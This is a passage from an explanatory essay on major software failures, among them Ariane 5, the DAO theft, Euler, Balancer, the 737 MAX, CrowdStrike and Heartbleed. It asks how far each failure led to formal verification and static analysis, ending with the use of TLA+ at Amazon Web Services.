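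These readings lead to different conclusions about proof. If the fault was an unprotected conversion, a tool that checks every conversion is enough, and it requires little work from its users. If the fault was an outdated assumption, a proof helps only if the assumption is recorded with it and somebody repeats the proof for each new rocket. A proof from the Ariane 4 period could have made matters worse by giving the engineers more confidence in the software. Le Lann's reading would require the most extensive proof, because it would also have to cover what the main computer does when both units fail. He warned that the main computer's failure to distinguish error messages from flight data could destroy another rocket even after the overflow was fixed.

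The first two readings are compatible. An analyser would have caught the overflow if its users had given it the right trajectory, or none, and had then taken the alarm seriously. Le Lann may be right about the deeper cause, but checking conversions was the part a company could turn into a product.

### Polyspace and Astrée

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in the late 1970s. The explosion gave researchers an urgent industrial problem to apply it to. Gilles Kahn, a researcher at INRIA, sat on the inquiry board, and other INRIA researchers were assigned to look for similar errors in the launcher's Ada code. One of them, Alain Deutsch, built an analyser for this purpose, and around 1999 he co-founded PolySpace Technologies to sell a commercial version.

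The product, PolySpace Verifier, checked programs in C and Ada for overflows, division by zero, uninitialised variables and other errors that can stop a program. PolySpace's *Automatic Detection of Runtime Errors* dates the product's development to Daedalus, an EU-funded research project, and reports that the company had an income of more than 2.4 million euros in 2001. The company's customers worked in fields including aerospace, railways, cars and energy. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes Daedalus as driven by the needs of users such as the aerospace group Aerospatiale-Matra.

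Ariane's manufacturer, EADS Launch Vehicles (now part of ArianeGroup), became a Polyspace customer. MathWorks' *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* reports that the company had tested 100,000 lines of Ada and still couldn't be sure it had found every error. It estimated that an error that took an hour to repair during development took more than 1,000 hours after deployment. The company began to run Polyspace on all its Ada software, including code from subcontractors. One of its engineers said they took most care over errors that halt the software, which is how the inertial units had failed. MathWorks now owns Polyspace, so it has an interest in presenting the product well.

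Airbus also took part in Daedalus, but the existing tools didn't suit it, for reasons Mauborgne lists in *ASTRÉE*. Airbus had no formal specifications, couldn't hire highly educated experts to run the tools, and couldn't investigate many false alarms. Its software already had very few bugs, so a tool that found only some of them would have been of little use. It also needed an analyser that handled rounding properly. Mauborgne gives the example of the Patriot missile, whose clock drifted because of a rounding error.

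Cousot claimed that an analyser built for one family of programs could be both faster and more precise than a general one. He and his colleagues in Paris began work informally in December 2001. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2002), in *Conception et Implantation d'un Analyseur Statique Spécialisé*, reported that their first version analysed 10,000 lines in under a minute with no false alarms. It used ranges like those in the example above, with many refinements. According to Cousot (2006), in *L'Analyseur Statique ASTRÉE*, the team developed this into Astrée in a publicly backed project from December 2002 to March 2006 and applied it to the Airbus A340's flight-control software. They then applied it to the software of the larger A380, which has about a million lines. Bertrane and colleagues also used Astrée on a safety unit in the docking software of ESA's first cargo spacecraft for the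 International Space Station, which an Ariane 5 launched in 2008.

*Is Static Analysis Successful?* (Cousot, 2020) reports that AbsInt, the German company that sells Astrée, had sold thousands of industrial licences. It also describes an evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, in which Astrée raised 36,316 alarms on a large set of deliberately faulty programs. The alarms covered all 18,954 known bugs and some real ones that nobody had listed. Cousot says that engineers can use such a tool on their own after about a month, and that this isn't true of theorem provers.

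### How much the explosion caused

The explosion probably started the use of abstract interpretation on European launchers, and it sped up the development of commercial tools. The theory was already almost twenty years old, but Deutsch built his analyser in response to the failure, and his company followed within about three years. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the aerospace industry was writing more and more software and testing was expensive.

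The explosion's influence on Airbus is less clear. Airbus had suffered no such failure, and the reasons Mauborgne gives concern cost and practicality. But engineers at Aerospatiale, the French partner in Airbus, had analysed electrical data from the failed flight for the investigation. Aerospatiale's successor, Aerospatiale-Matra, then helped to drive Daedalus, which brought Airbus together with PolySpace and the Cousots. So the explosion may have helped Airbus indirectly, by creating tools and contacts, without being the reason Airbus wanted proof.

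Airbus also had a reason to continue that was independent of Ariane. Aviation authorities accept some proofs in place of tests under DO-333, and Cousot notes that Astrée is qualified to replace unit tests for run-time errors. Airbus France also uses CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, which covers part of the gap between a proved program and its machine code. In a paper that Cousot reproduces, Miné and David Delmas of Airbus describe extending Astrée to programs whose parts run at the same time. The French electricity company EDF also had no comparable accident, but by 2014 it had used Polyspace for more than ten years to assess safety software in nuclear power plants.

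Both Airbus and EDF thus made lasting investments in verification. The evidence for launchers is weaker because MathWorks' account is undated, but it describes a routine check on all Ada code, not a single inspection after the explosion. These analyses prove only that certain errors can't happen, not that the rocket will steer correctly, so they are a narrower commitment than the proofs behind Line 14 of the Paris metro.

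European standards require even less. ECSS-Q-ST-80, the software quality standard for European space projects, requires suppliers to define and justify how they will make critical software dependable. It mentions formal proof as one possible measure, alongside others such as defensive programming, full code inspection and independent testing. Launcher makers can therefore use abstract interpretation, but no rule requires it. Cousot complains that, outside aviation, the analysis tools themselves face almost no requirements either, so a company can "run any tool to have a clear conscience".

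## The DAO theft, 2016: money lost through a contract that could not be changed

Unlike Ariane 5's engineers, who could correct their software between launches, the programmers of The DAO, an investment fund, could not correct theirs even while a thief was emptying the fund. The DAO ran on a blockchain called Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers keep identical copies of. The ledger records who owns Ethereum's currency, ether, and stores smart contracts, which are programs that can hold ether and pay it out according to their code. Anyone can call a contract's functions, but nobody can edit its code once it is on the ledger unless its programmers built in a way to replace it.

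Investors bought tokens in The DAO with ether and voted on which projects to finance. By late May 2016 the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million, according to Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016). That was around 15% of all ether in existence. On 17 June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, which *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) estimates was worth roughly $60 million. Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, had urged people to stay out of the fund.

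### Paying before subtracting

A simplified version of the faulty code looks like this:

```
withdraw():
    amount = balance[caller]
    if amount is 0: stop
    send amount to caller
    balance[caller] = 0
```

The last two lines are in the wrong order. If the caller is itself a contract, sending it ether runs a function that its owner wrote, and that function can call `withdraw` again. The new call reads the old balance because the earlier call hasn't reached its last line.

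Suppose the contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker and 90 to other people:

| Event | Ether in the contract | Attacker's recorded balance | Paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| First call pays out | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's code calls again, and second call pays out | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Second call sets the balance to 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| First call sets the balance to 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

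The contract still owes the other people 90 ether but has only 80. Programmers call this fault reentrancy.

A verifier would check that the contract always holds at least as much ether as the sum of its recorded balances. At the start both figures are 100. After the first payment the contract holds 90, but the balances still add up to 100, so the rule already fails when the attacker's code begins to run. An honest withdrawal also breaks the rule, but only until the last line runs, so a test with an honest user would pass. The B method requires an invariant like this to hold only before and after each operation, but in a smart contract it must also hold whenever an operation calls somebody else's code, because that code can start another operation that relies on the invariant.

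Swapping the last two lines fixes the fault. The contract then reduces the total of the balances to 90 before it sends anything, so the total matches the 90 ether that remain when the caller's code runs. If that code calls the contract again, the caller's balance is already 0 and the contract sends nothing.

The real code was longer. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) traced the theft to a function that let investors leave by splitting off a "child" fund. The function moved the investor's share into the child, then paid any reward due, and only then reduced the investor's balance. The attacker called the function again during the reward payment, about 30 times in one transaction. The attacker could repeat the whole process by moving the tokens to another account just before the balance went to zero.

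Slock.it, the company that wrote the framework for The DAO, had just repaired the reward function. Daian showed that the theft would have worked on the repaired version too, because the reward function still gave the recipient control before the splitting function had updated its records. He thought reviewers had missed the fault because they tend to check functions one at a time. A proof about the reward function alone could have failed to reveal it for the same reason.

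### Two years of warnings

Sirer recalls that his colleague Andrew Miller had warned about reentrancy in August 2014. An audit of Ethereum by the firm Least Authority had also identified it, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). In early June 2016 Christian Reitwiessner, the creator of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, pointed out a reentrancy attack on wallet contracts. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reports that the news then spread to people examining The DAO. On 12 June, five days before the theft began, Slock.it's founder wrote that the problem put no DAO funds at risk, according to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*.

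Experts had also reviewed the code. Slock.it had hired a security firm, Déjà vu Security, to audit it and asked Solidity's designer to look at it. But they could not check it against an independent specification, because nobody had written down what The DAO was supposed to do. For the same reason, Hacking Distributed doubted whether the theft counted as a hack. The May call for a moratorium had not identified the fault either. It mainly objected that The DAO's rules rewarded investors for voting strategically.

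### One loss reversed, another left alone

The attacker could not spend the ether immediately because the rules locked it in a child fund for 27 days. On the day of the theft, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described a proposed software change that would freeze it there (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). Developers abandoned the freeze after they learned that attackers could use it to clog the network.

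Ethereum's developers then prepared a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that splits the ledger in two if some participants refuse it. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) explained that at block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in a list of accounts to a new contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The faulty contract's code would stay the same, but the contract would have no ether left.

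The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether, including a large sum that volunteers had taken out of The DAO to protect it from further theft. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added new blocks to the ledger, adopted the change. Others continued the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Sirer puts Ethereum Classic's value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. The transfer remains part of Ethereum's specification, in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*.

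Although the contract could not be changed, the loss could be reversed. This depended on the 27-day lock, which gave people time to agree, and on the size of the theft, which gave them a reason to. Hacking Distributed had warned that if people can undo a smart contract, it is hard to say how it improves on a paper one.

Ethereum's community undid the DAO theft by changing the ledger, but that remedy seemed too drastic after a later loss. In November 2017 a user froze about 514,000 ether, worth some $150 million, in 587 wallets made by the software company Parity Technologies. The wallets relied on one shared contract for most of their code, and nobody had registered an owner for it. The user became its owner, apparently by accident, and called a function that deleted it. Parity had published this contract in July, after a thief took about 150,000 ether by exploiting the previous version.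 In August someone suggested registering an owner, but Parity treated this as a matter of convenience. A verification tool could have checked that no outsider could delete the shared code, if anyone had thought to specify that rule.

In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the code. In a vote weighted by holdings of ether, 55% opposed it and 39% supported it, and Ethereum never adopted it. About 60% of the frozen ether belonged to Polkadot, another blockchain project led by Parity's founder, so restoring the code would have helped far fewer people than reversing the DAO theft had. A second reversal would also have made reversals look like a policy.

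### Proof at Ethereum, before and after

Ethereum's programmers had started working on formal verification before The DAO theft. *In Formal Verification Push, Ethereum Seeks Smart Contract Certainty* (Rizzo, 2016) dates the first prototypes to October 2015. These prototypes translated a small part of Solidity into the input language of Why3, a tool for proving programs correct.

The theft brought money and attention to formal verification. That day, Buterin named formal verification tools among the prime candidates for grants. On 26 July, six days after the fork, *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (Reitwiessner, 2016) used The DAO to explain to programmers why testing wasn't enough. On 1 September, *Dev Update* (Reitwiessner, 2016) announced that Ethereum had hired a formal verification engineer, Yoichi Hirai, who had been writing proof tools for it in his spare time.

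Hirai thought his profession made sense only in rare cases, where the thing to verify follows short, simple rules, carries a lot of value and is hard to get right, and where the people around it know that this matters, though he qualified the last condition with "maybe". Ethereum did well on simplicity, since the specification that attracted him, which defines the virtual machine that runs every contract, was 32 pages long.

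One of the first tasks was to turn that document into a formal model, which defines exactly what each instruction does to a contract's money and memory. Engineers can then prove properties of the compiled code that runs, without trusting the compiler. By November 2018, Alt and Reitwiessner could list several such models in *SMT-based Verification of Solidity Smart Contracts*, and they were building a checker into the Solidity compiler.

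Companies took up the work too. Runtime Verification, which already did formal verification in other industries, proved that the contract through which people deposit ether to help run the network is correct. Certora, founded in 2018, sells an automatic prover for contracts. Certora (2020) used it on the lending service Aave, with rules the two companies' teams wrote. The prover and a manual review found bugs, and Aave promptly fixed all the serious ones. In *Formally Verifying the World's Most Popular Smart Contract*, Tong proved that the contract for Wrapped ETH, a token that stands for ether, always holds as much ether as it has issued tokens.

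Not all the blockchains that advertised formal proof from the start did so because of the theft. The 2014 white paper for Tezos already promoted it as a good candidate for formal proofs, and work on Cardano, which also emphasised formal methods, began in 2015. Scilla, a contract language published in 2018, is a better example of a response to the theft. It rules out the DAO fault by making a contract finish its own calculations before sending anything.

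The DAO theft therefore sped up Ethereum's use of formal proof but did not start it. The work has lasted ten years, although much of the money now goes to verifying the blockchain's own software instead of contracts. The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes the largest programme. A zkEVM runs a batch of transactions and produces a short cryptographic proof that it followed the rules, so other computers can check the proof instead of repeating the work. A faulty zkEVM could certify transactions that broke the rules, and the programme uses formal verification to prevent that. The cryptographic proof doesn't show that a contract is correct, so even a perfect zkEVM would have certified the DAO theft as valid. Hicks (2026), who leads the work, calls the software involved large, complex and unstable, whereas Hirai's rules were short and simple.

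Ethereum Foundation (2026) lists a grant to Verity, a language with a formally verified compiler in which programmers can state and prove what a contract does. Reitwiessner had already listed a verified compiler "for a tiny language" as a future project in September 2016. Crypto Valley Journal's *The DAO relaunches as Ethereum Security Fund with 220 million dollars* (2026) reports that ether from The DAO that nobody reclaimed after the fork will pay for work on Ethereum's security, a broader aim than proof.

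Several services that handle very large sums, including Aave, Compound and MakerDAO, have had parts of their code verified. Adding up the money in such contracts would overstate how much is protected, because the total would have included partly verified pools that thieves emptied in 2025.

### Robbed after the experts had checked

Euler was a lending service on Ethereum whose first version had gone through six audits, according to DL News. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from it. Veridise, a company that audits contracts, traces the theft to a function that Euler had added in an upgrade months earlier. The function let users donate their deposits to Euler's reserves, which reduced their collateral but not their debt. Unlike every other function that changed a balance, it did not check that the user could still cover the debt.

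The attacker took out huge loans, donated enough collateral to make the account insolvent, and then used another account to buy the remaining collateral at the discount Euler offered to anyone who cleared a bad loan. Euler lacked the property that no user can become insolvent by their own action. Even a proof that the original version had this property would not have protected Euler unless somebody repeated it after the upgrade.

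Euler got its money back without a fork. Roberts (2023) describes how its team pressured the attacker into returning it, and Euler Finance values the recovery at $240 million, more than the original loss because the price of ether had risen. The company still spent heavily on its second version. Euler Finance reports that two Certora engineers worked in-house for six months to guide the design and verify parts of the code, and DL News counts 45 audits by 13 firms. The loss led Euler to use formal verification even though it recovered the money, but it will be 2033 before anyone can say whether that investment lasted.

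The theft from Balancer, an exchange for trading tokens, is a harder test of formal methods because Certora had proved properties of its pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that attackers took more than $100 million across nine blockchains on 3 November 2025. They exploited a rounding error. When a buyer requested an amount of a token, the contract converted that amount to a standard value and rounded down, so the buyer paid slightly too little. A comment in the code described the expected impact of the rounding as "minimal".

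It usually was. Suppose that each unit of a token is worth 1.1 and the contract keeps only whole numbers:

| Units bought | True value | Value after rounding | Undercharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9 | 9 | 9% |
| 999 | 1,098.9 | 1,098 | 0.08% |
| 999,999 | 1,099,998.9 | 1,099,998 | 0.00008% |

The attacker therefore had to make the pool tiny first. Balancer let users borrow a pool's own share tokens within a transaction, and the attacker traded borrowed shares for nearly everything in the pool. The attacker then made a long series of very small purchases, at least 65 in one transaction according to Rekt's *Balancer*. Each one lowered the value that the contract calculated for the pool. This made shares cheap, so the attacker could buy back enough to repay the loan and keep the difference.

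In Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the company explains what it had proved in 2022:

- Users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total.
- Nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool.

Both can hold while a pool sells its contents too cheaply. Certora names two properties that would have exposed the fault: trading one token for another and back never makes a profit, and no operation lowers the value of a share. It had also simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, which can hide small rounding errors. So the specification was too weak, and the model may have been too coarse. Certora has an obvious interest in concluding that better proofs would have worked, but it openly acknowledges the limits of its work on Balancer's next version. The full calculations were too complex for its prover, so it proved the first property for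 a simplified pool and used tests for the rest.

The auditing firm Trail of Bits came close to finding the weakness in 2021, when it reported a similar rounding problem in a related type of pool. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem and recorded its severity as undetermined. When the firm reviewed the affected pools in 2022, the agreed scope did not include the arithmetic library. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, say that their reviews took place before Balancer introduced the weakness.

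Balancer could pause its newer pools within about 20 minutes of the first alert, but the period for pausing the older ones had expired. On Berachain, a smaller blockchain where an exchange had copied Balancer's code, the operators halted the network and used a hard fork to recover $12.86 million. Rekt puts the total recovered or frozen at $38.4 million, out of about $128 million taken.

### Why proof stayed optional

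On the day of the DAO theft, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had more experience or better tools. Euler and Balancer each lost at least ten times that. Sirer writes that audits became standard practice after The DAO, and for most projects an audit still seems to be enough to attract money.

Part of the reason is that the tools cannot supply the specification. Grant Passmore, whose company launched a verification product for contracts in September 2016, told Rizzo that he couldn't say whether it would have caught the DAO fault, because "you have to know what to look for". Checkers now look for reentrancy. But rounding was not a common worry in 2021, and Certora could not name the properties that would have protected Balancer until after the theft.

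Fuzzing, a cheaper alternative to proof, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for broken rules. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) reports that the firm's fuzzer took only minutes on a laptop to find two bugs that had been advertised as discoveries of formal verification. The firm had trouble finding other public bugs that only formal verification had uncovered. The comparison somewhat favors fuzzing, since Trail of Bits makes fuzzers and already knew which rules to test. One of the bugs had been in MakerDAO's live code for four years before a prover exposed it. Still, for a company with a fixed security budget, the result is a fair argument for writing down the rules and fuzzing them before attempting proof.

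Many large thefts don't involve faulty contracts. Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether, lost $292 million in 2026 after attackers compromised the one outside signer that approved messages between blockchains. Runtime Verification points out that the contract that released the money worked as its designers intended. Hacken's *The Euler Finance Hack Explained* attributes 88% of the $764 million lost in the second quarter of 2026 to operational failures. Hacken sells security services, and other firms may classify thefts differently, but a team that has just read about Kelp will probably prioritize protecting its signing keys. Sirer expects contract bugs to become more dangerous again as AI systems learn to find them faster than people can fix them.

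Many contracts now also include a way to pause them or replace their code. An error in such a contract is less final than it was for The DAO, so proving the code correct before release is less urgent.

The people who would gain most from formal proof rarely commission it. When a contract fails, its depositors bear most of the loss, while its developers lose fees, reputation and any money they had deposited themselves. Depositors can move their money to another service within minutes, but few can read a specification, and there is no single buyer, like RATP in Paris, that can insist on proof for all of them.

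## Failures that changed little, and proof adopted without a public failure

The Pentium bug, the Ariane 5 explosion and the DAO theft each sped up someone's use of proof, but proof was not among the main remedies after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the CrowdStrike outage. The Heartbleed flaw encouraged some use of proof, mostly outside the project that made the mistake. Engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted formal methods without citing any public failure as their reason.

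### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the causes were much the same. A faulty sensor reported too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS responded by repeatedly moving a surface on the tail to push the nose down while the pilots fought to bring it back up. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

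The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry didn't mention this, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

Whether a proof would have helped depends on the rule. Let *a* be the true angle, *r* the sensor's reading and *L* the angle above which MCAS should act. In simplified form, engineers could have tried to prove either of these:

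- MCAS pushes the nose down ⇒ *r* > *L*
- MCAS pushes the nose down ⇒ *a* > *L*

A program that reads only one sensor can crash the aircraft even if it satisfies the first rule. It can't satisfy the second rule, because a faulty sensor can make *r* much larger than *a*. If MCAS acts only when two sensors agree, engineers can prove that it satisfies the second rule to within a small margin, assuming at most one sensor is faulty.

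Federal guidelines also wrongly assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Courthouse News reports that Boeing had test data in which they took more than ten. Boeing did not share the data with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and was not required to. A proof about the software would not have corrected the four-second assumption.

In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, and a year later it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Before the aircraft could fly again, the FAA required MCAS to take data from both sensors, as KSL's *US House report* describes, and required new pilot training. Congress also tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers. None of this obliged Boeing to prove its software correct, although aviation authorities already accepted some proofs in place of tests and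 Airbus was using such proofs.

Boeing may have done more formal analysis than it has made public, and the ten-year test can't be applied until 2029. So far, the crashes suggest that even hundreds of deaths and enormous costs to the manufacturer don't necessarily lead it to adopt formal proof, especially when adding a second sensor is the more obvious remedy.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine.

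Eighteen days later the company published the exact fault in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The file contained patterns that Falcon compares with what other programs are doing. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When a new pattern asked for the 21st, Falcon read past the end of the list, took what it found there for a memory address, and crashed when it tried to use that address. The mismatch had survived several checks:

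| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the two numbers |
| Twelve automated test cases | Each accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never looked it up |
| Earlier files sent to customers | They didn't use the 21st input either |
| Automatic validation of the new file | It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs |

The validator failed in much the same way as the checkers at La Milesse, who had compared signalling data with a file that was already wrong.

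Abstract interpretation could have flagged this error without a specification. The list has 20 places, numbered 0 to 19. If the analyser assumes that the data file can specify any place number, it can't show that the number is below 20, so it raises an alarm. The programmer can remove the alarm by checking the number before each read, which is essentially the check that CrowdStrike added on 25 July. A real analyser might have raised many false alarms on a program of this size, but such tools had been finding faults of this kind for two decades.

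The loss fell mainly on customers. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurance services firm Parametrix that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Insurance would cover at most 10% to 20% of that. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of the estimated loss to health care, $1.15 billion to finance and $0.86 billion to air travel.

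Delta Air Lines claimed $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). In January 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by investors, Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports. CrowdStrike's shares fell 36% within two weeks of the outage, but Computer Weekly reports that they had more than recovered a year later.

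CrowdStrike's remedies were sensible and mostly cheap. The company made its build tools compare the two numbers, tested every input, ran fuzzing, hired two outside firms to review the code, and began sending new files to a few machines before the rest. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that Falcon can now detect repeated crashes and restart in a safe mode, and that customers can choose when to accept new files. Neither document mentions formal proof. Sending files out in stages also limits the damage from errors nobody has thought of, which a proof about memory would not do.

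The outage therefore counts against the claim that a huge loss with a precisely known cause is enough to bring about the adoption of formal methods. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the losses, and within ten days the number of Windows computers with Falcon online was about 99% of what it had been before the outage.

### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed, a bug that became public in April 2014, also involved reading past the end of some data. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used for encrypted connections. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature let one computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message for the other to send back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that number. If an attacker sent the five letters "hello" and gave their length as 20,000, the server would return "hello" followed by the next 19,995 characters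 in its memory. As *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes, these could include other users' data and the private keys that protect a site's connections.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the loss from Heartbleed, partly because an attack usually left no trace in a server's records. Website operators paid to repair their systems and replace their keys, and their users bore the risk of stolen data. The small team behind OpenSSL had little money to pay anyone. The fix added a check on the stated length. Large technology companies then funded full-time developers and an audit for OpenSSL through the non-profit Linux Foundation. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes widely used open-source programs, and named Heartbleed as the reason.

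Proof also followed, but in a separate project. Ahman and colleagues recount that Microsoft Research began Project Everest in 2016 with INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. *Everest* (2017), the project's statement of purpose, called the existing software "extremely brittle" and described headline-grabbing attacks and emergency patches many times a year. Project members later named Heartbleed as one of several high-profile attacks that had drawn attention to these weaknesses. The others included a flaw in Apple's code and one in the design of the connection protocol itself.

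Judging by the dates, Heartbleed didn't start this work. Some of the same researchers had published miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol, in 2013, and Microsoft already employed experts in cryptography and verification. But Heartbleed and the other attacks made it easier to argue for a much larger project, so they probably sped up the work.

Everest's cryptographic library, HACL\*, comes with proofs that the code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't and that its results match a mathematical specification. It also guarantees that secret keys don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses, because otherwise an attacker could learn about a key by measuring how long a calculation takes. These guarantees address the problems in existing libraries that Mozilla cited when explaining why it put parts of HACL\* into its Firefox browser: memory errors,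 leaks through side effects such as timing, and mistakes in arithmetic on very large numbers. Microsoft lists the private networking software WireGuard as another user.

The proofs took a lot of work. EverCrypt, which combines HACL\* with verified assembly code, required about 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs to produce 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly. But its speed compared well with that of the best unverified libraries, so developers could use verified code without sacrificing performance.

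The verified cryptographic code that Firefox and WireGuard adopted would not have stopped Heartbleed, because the flaw was in the code that handles messages. Cryptography was easier to verify because its algorithms have published mathematical definitions and seldom change. Intel's engineers could similarly rely on a standard for arithmetic.

This work is now about ten years old and still growing. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes verified code that Microsoft has released for its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. The code covers SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), researchers used AI to write proofs for a library in the messaging app Signal. They cite a different OpenSSL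 failure as motivation, in which a change made for the Debian operating system left keys easy to guess. The AI system's work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99, though people had already supplied the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts, and the proofs don't cover the faster versions of the code written for particular processors.

Heartbleed partly supports the claim. It strengthened the case for proof in the sector, but the most widely adopted verified code addressed a different part of the problem.

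### Amazon Web Services, since 2011

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stores other companies' data and runs their software. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, its use of formal specification began with an engineer, Chris Newcombe, who was unhappy with the quality of several systems he had designed or reviewed, because bugs kept appearing even though the systems were successful. AWS could detect bugs and limit their effects, but it couldn't recover customer data that a bug had permanently destroyed, so Newcombe wanted to prevent such bugs.

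He didn't consider formal methods at first, because he shared the common view that they worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind after reading how the researcher Pamela Zave had used a formal method to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected design from MIT. He eventually chose TLA+, a language for describing every sequence of events that a system allows. Its model checker can check rules such as "committed data is never lost".

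The engineers don't cite an outage as their reason. A prominent one occurred in April 2011, when EBS, the AWS service that provides virtual disks, failed for days in one region and lost a small amount of data. That outage may have influenced them more than their account suggests. But colleagues took little interest in TLA+ until Tim Rath needed to check DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012.

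DynamoDB keeps copies of its data in several data centres. Rath had tested the system extensively with simulated failures and written informal proofs of the design. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, and the shortest version had 35 steps. Reviews and tests had missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more of them wouldn't have found it.

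Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list what the first projects found:

| Service | Part modelled | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed improvements |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first attempt to fix it |
| DynamoDB | Copying data and tracking servers | 939 | 3 bugs |
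| EBS | Managing disks | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, but one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing servers | 318 | 1 bug |

The checker missed the bug in the lock manager because nobody had set it to check that the system would eventually respond. These results also concern designs rather than running code. When colleagues asked how they could know that the code matched the design, the engineers admitted they couldn't.

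Newcombe called his presentation to other engineers "Debugging Designs", and he and his colleagues at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", which many people associated with impractical research. A team working on S3 asked for help as soon as it saw the presentation. After that project found bugs, management recommended TLA+ to other S3 teams and later set aside engineers' time for it. By 2014 seven teams had used it, and Amazon Web Services (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code. AWS passes the ten-year test and is the clearest evidence here that a company can adopt formal methods because the methods keep exposing serious bugs before customers encounter them. RATP had a similar reason to continue after SACEM.

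*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how the company's practice has since broadened. Many engineers found TLA+ too mathematical, so since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which they describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that reads always return the latest saved version of a file. A newer tool, PObserve, compares logs from running systems with their P specifications, which partly addresses the earlier question of whether the code matches the design.

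AWS reserves full proof for a few critical parts. One is Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Engineers proved security properties of a version written for verification, then tested whether the version customers use behaves the same way. Another is Firecracker, which keeps different customers' programs apart on the same machine. Engineers proved key properties of its code that handles requests from untrusted programs.

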